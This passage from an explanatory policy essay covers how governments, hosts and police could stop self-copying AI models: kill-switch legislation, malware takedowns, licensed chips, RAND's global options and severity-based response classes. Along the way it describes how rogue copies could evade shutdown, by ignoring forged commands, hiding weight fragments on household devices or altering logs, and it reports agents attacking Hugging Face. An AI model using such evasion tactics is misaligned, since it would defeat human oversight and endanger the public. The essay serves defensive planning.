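The House bill gives some support to Kennedy's fear. After a covered incident, even one that harmed no one, the secretary could order a company to suspend users whom the secretary considers likely to break the law or the service's terms. A hostile official might try to use this power against critics. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the secretary would have to report it to Congress. But the bill sets no expiry date for orders, and the first appeal goes to the official who issued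 the order. A time limit and a quick review by a judge would make abuse harder without delaying the initial stop.

Lieu replies that the government already intervenes, but with worse tools than his bill would provide. He argues that in June it had to improvise with an export-control order that set no risk thresholds and allowed no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He is right that defeating his bill would not prevent the government from shutting down AI systems. However, the bill leaves the export-control powers in place, so an official who found its procedure inconvenient might still use them.

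False alarms are also a risk when officials decide. A developer loses revenue from a needless shutdown, whereas an official who fails to prevent a disaster may lose their job, so officials may be too quick to order a stop. Gentler measures help with this. Suppose that the warning in the earlier example has only a 0.2 per cent chance of being right. The expected harm is then

0.002 × $5 billion = $10 million,

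which doesn't justify a shutdown that costs $25 million. If slowing the model would prevent half of that harm and cost $2 million, it would still be worthwhile. The secretary could then act on weak evidence and leave a full shutdown for stronger evidence.

Some critics think the debate focuses too much on kill switches. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports human-controlled kill switches for agents, but its co-founder Bill Gates calls them "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle. The incidents of 2026 mostly support Gates's view, since developers could generally stop their agents but were slow to realize they needed to.

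The Stop Rogue AI Act is meant to help businesses and federal agencies see dangerous agents on their own networks and stop them before they do damage, according to Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. An organisation that followed the guidelines could cut off an agent without waiting for the agent's developer or the government to decide.

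## Stopping copies that no developer controls

When copies of a model run on machines its developer can't reach, others have to stop them, such as cloud companies, police, chip makers or governments. Their options range from deleting a program on one computer to detonating nuclear warheads in space, and the options with the widest reach also do the most damage to bystanders. Police have often used the narrower options against ordinary malicious software, which gives some evidence of what would work against a model.

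### Removing malicious software from other people's computers

If a copy runs on rented computers, the cloud company can close the account within minutes of identifying it. A copy on a hacked machine is harder to remove, because the owner usually doesn't know it is there. Police have cleaned up hacked machines by taking over the servers that controlled them.

Emotet was malicious software that spread by e-mail and installed other harmful programs, including ransomware. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, investigators got into Emotet's servers and found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that seemed to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021. The police replaced the malware on servers in their jurisdiction with their own file. Infected computers downloaded this file as a routine update, which cut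 them off from Emotet's operators.

The police operation in January 2021 contained Emotet but did not immediately remove it. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the police file also carried a command to uninstall Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April, by each computer's own clock. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the number of computers at roughly a million. The file did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed. In November 2021 criminals revived Emotet through computers infected with TrickBot, a program that Emotet had once helped to spread.

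A version of the spying program PlugX that spread on USB drives took longer to remove. American prosecutors say China paid a hacking group to develop it. The French security company Sekoia paid $7, according to The Record, for the internet address that infected machines reported to, and then saw 90,000 to 100,000 different IP addresses contact it every day.

PlugX could be removed because it had a built-in command to delete itself, which a single reply from the control server could trigger, according to slides from the Botconf talk *Unplugging PlugX* (2024). Half of the encryption key was written into the program and the server supplied the other half, so anyone who controlled the server's address could send PlugX commands.

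Sekoia found the server in September 2023, and French police controlled it by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. The FBI tested the delete command to make sure it didn't affect anything else on the computers, and obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*). Under a separate legal framework for ten countries, Sekoia counted 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses (The Hacker News, 2024).

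The American operation ended about 16 months after Sekoia found the server, and even then the removal was probably incomplete. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* explains that the command could clean a USB drive only if the drive was plugged in at the time. Any infected drive that was unplugged could start the worm again later.

### Whether removal would work on a model

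The police succeeded because each program obeyed orders from servers that the police could take over. A copied model doesn't need orders, since it can plan for itself. Copies that work together need somewhere to exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and defenders could take that place over. But if the copies checked a digital signature on each message, they would ignore forged orders.

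PlugX also stayed much the same while courts and police prepared. AI copies that doubled in number only once every three months would grow about 40-fold in 16 months, and they might change their methods when they noticed others disappearing. Removing many copies at once would give the rest less time to react. Emotet's uninstall was close to simultaneous, but it followed local clocks, so computers in Asia removed the program hours before those in America, and a model could use those hours to move.

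In some ways a model is easier to find than the PlugX malware, because a hosting company can look for large files and heavy chip use without knowing how the model behaves. During the Emotet operation, the FBI told more than 20 American hosting companies about compromised addresses on their networks and alerted authorities in over 50 countries. Working with the people who run the machines is slow, but it would probably matter more against a model than a delete command would.

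### Chips that need a renewable licence

A switch built into the chips would avoid the need to break into anyone's computer. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, sets out the idea, and *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, discusses a version of it. A protected part of the chip would hold a licence, a digital certificate with an expiry date and the signature of a regulator or the chip's maker. The chip would check the licence regularly, and the owner would have to renew it before it expired. Without a valid licence, the chip would slow down or stop.

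To stop a chip, the issuer only has to refuse to renew its licence. This works even if the chip is offline or its user ignores all messages. The delay depends on the length of the licence. If licences last 30 days and their expiry dates are evenly spread, refusing every renewal stops half the chips within 15 days and the last after 30. One-day licences would stop chips much faster, but then a day's breakdown at the issuer would stop every chip in the scheme.

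A chip's licence doesn't show which model the chip is running. To stop a rogue copy, the issuer must either know which chips it is using or refuse licences to everyone in a region, which would also stop models used by hospitals and banks.

Chips already in use are mostly outside such a scheme, because the check has to sit in hardware or built-in software that the owner can't replace. CNAS points out that leading chips already contain much of the necessary security hardware. An update could therefore add the check to some of them, but somebody who is deliberately running a stolen model would not install it. Newer chips would gradually outnumber the old ones, though this is less reassuring than it sounds. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 14 H100s, so if a million unlicensed chips of that size remained, they could hold

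1,000,000 / 14 ≈ 71,000 copies.

Critics object that the issuer could abuse its power, for example by switching off a rival country's data centres during a trade dispute. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve a decision, which they compare to the permissive action links on nuclear weapons. Critics also worry about security, because someone who stole the signing key could license any chip, and someone who blocked renewals could shut down thousands of companies. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, that such a switch would be a gift to hackers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in reassuring customers abroad, but its argument is much the same as General Power's about missiles, and requiring several approvals does not fully answer it.

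In 2026, licensed AI chips were still essentially a proposal. Gruetzemacher suggested in May that robots could have a similar authorisation enforced in their hardware, but said that such ideas need much more technical detail. American lawmakers have focused on tracking chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to verify their location, which would help find a smuggled chip but would not stop it from running.

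### RAND's three options with global reach

Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. It considers an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear detonation, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI deployed against the rogue system.

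The first option is to explode nuclear warheads at high altitude, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits. The strongest pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre at the ground, so a one-centimetre antenna would pick up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,

enough to ruin many small components. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and therefore the voltage to 50. Large data centres often have shielding of this kind, so the machines that matter most to the AI might survive. Vermeer thinks nobody can know the real effect without setting off a pulse.

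The number of warheads is another difficulty. Each one covers only about 100,000 square kilometres with a strong field, so reaching a tenth of the world's land takes

15 million / 100,000 = 150 detonations,

with pauses in between for the atmosphere to recover. Power grids would suffer badly, and people might need them more than the AI did. Other nuclear powers would also see what looked exactly like a first strike, and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a workable option at all, and where the targets are known, cutting the power to particular data centres would do far less harm.

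An internet shutdown is meant to stop the AI from copying itself further and to cut its copies off from one another. Vermeer considers three ways to cause one.

- The large "backbone" networks could stop announcing which addresses they can reach, so that traffic no longer finds its way. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act together.
- The root servers of the domain name system, which turns names of websites into numerical addresses, could go offline. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. However, stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
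- Governments could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the cables under the sea. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 cables, besides satellites and private links.

All three would disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and much else, and would leave every existing copy running. A copy that has its own weights and power could therefore keep running through a shutdown of the whole internet, which Thinh Nguyen claims is the only guaranteed way to stop it. A shutdown would also hinder defenders, since police removed the Emotet and PlugX malware over the internet.

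A partial shutdown might still be more useful than Vermeer's discussion suggests, because it slows large files much more than short messages. At one megabit a second, the trillion-parameter model takes 97 days to copy. The weights of a model with 27 billion parameters, at one byte each, take

216 billion bits / 1 million bits a second = 216,000 seconds = 2.5 days.

Slowing the network would greatly delay the spread of the largest models. It would hardly affect coordination between existing copies, because a ten-kilobyte message takes less than a tenth of a second to send.

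Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the AI with other AI. "Digital vermin" would be programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue copies and delete them. Both would have to break into other people's computers. The vermin would also take computing power from the owners, and Slammer showed how much disruption a program can cause just by spreading. A built-in off-switch would make the vermin easier to clean up afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

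A hunter AI must be able to beat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict. Its operators could give it whole data centres, which is an advantage over a rogue AI that has to find machines wherever it can. He rates AI tools as relatively more likely to work than the other options, but stresses that they are highly speculative.

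The order in which defenders use these measures also matters. Vermeer suggests sending in the AI tools first and then restricting the internet. Gruetzemacher would rather use a hunter after containment, because the hunter doesn't immediately cut the AI off from anything it needs. But if containment has taken the network down, the hunter can't move between networks either, and someone would have to carry it to each isolated one.

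Vermeer excluded local measures, such as isolating one network, and anything that needs long negotiations. His pessimism therefore applies to one country acting suddenly with worldwide effect. He thinks governments that had planned together would have better options.

### What a simulated cabinet wanted to know

Little of that planning seems to exist. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write down how staff should escalate a warning and practise the procedure regularly, and it suggests that governments track large computing resources.

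RAND has also run a two-hour crisis exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In each of its four runs, participants played the president's senior security advisers. About a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

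The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly do both, and a week of military mobilisation would make it much harder to ask for China's help later.

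Attribution unsurprisingly came up in every run, because the designers had withheld the culprit's identity. The incompatibility of the responses is a more useful finding, because it means a government can't simply try them all. A week's delay is plausible, since it took nine days for the attack on Hugging Face to be publicly attributed to OpenAI's agents.

Participants also looked for steps that would be right whoever was to blame. They chose strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They doubted that the government could shut down many such machines at short notice, because it would need help from the companies that make and run them, some of which are foreign. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines, while others worried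 about security and civil rights.

They also wanted a private channel to China for this kind of emergency. The United States announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel has not yet been used in a crisis of this size.

### Matching the response to the severity

Gruetzemacher's scheme provides the thresholds that Somani and colleagues found missing. It sorts incidents into three classes by how much infrastructure people have to restrict, and it has different measures for accidents and for AIs that are working against people.

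| Class | If an AI is working against people | If it is an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious restriction of infrastructure, at most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic off-switches, isolated environments, human checkpoints |
| 1: serious restrictions | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks |
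| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting power and production, despite catastrophic damage | Coordinated shutdowns across borders |

The rule for moving up a class is that the incident should do roughly as much damage as the response. Against an adversary, each measure stays in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher's dormant copies, for example, could be pieces of the weights hidden on household devices, which a small program reassembles when it detects news that people are lifting the restrictions.

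To see how the scheme would work, suppose that a hosting company finds a self-copying model on one hacked server, where it has been running for ten days, Mandiant's median time for detecting an intruder. If the number of copies doubles every five days, there are now

2² = 4 copies,

and isolating a few servers would be enough, which is a Class 0 response. If the number doubles every day, there are

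2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies,

perhaps in dozens of countries, and responders may need the network restrictions of Class 1. The server looks the same in both cases.

Responders could act on a probability instead of waiting to be sure. Suppose that Class 1 measures cost $20 billion, that the larger outbreak would do $200 billion of harm, and that the measures have an even chance of preventing it. They are then worthwhile if the probability p of the larger outbreak satisfies

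p × 0.5 × $200 billion > $20 billion,

which means that p has to be above 20 per cent. But nobody has observed such an outbreak, so officials would have little basis for choosing between 5 and 50 per cent. By the next day, the faster outbreak would have doubled again.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and describes the boundaries between the classes as grey. He argues that the response should still work when detection is poor. That seems right for automatic circuit breakers, which act on a fixed measurement, but less so for responses that people are supposed to scale up in proportion to a threat they can't yet measure.

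The first Class 0 steps can supply some of the missing information. In the example, the server would have sent out the model's weights once per doubling, so its hosting company's traffic records should show about two very large transfers in the slow case and ten in the fast one. Those records are better evidence than the server's own logs, which the model could have altered. Responders can also use the transfers' destinations to decide where to look next.

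Tracing the copies could take hours if every hosting provider responds promptly, and weeks if each new address requires a request to a foreign court. It works less well if the model was transferred in small pieces, or if thieves had already sold copies to several buyers. It also doesn't measure how capable the model is, which matters as much as the number of copies, since four copies inside a power company's control systems could be more dangerous than a thousand on idle servers. Responders could therefore often recognise a small, recent outbreak in time, but would probably identify a Class 2 emergency only after it had become very hard to contain.
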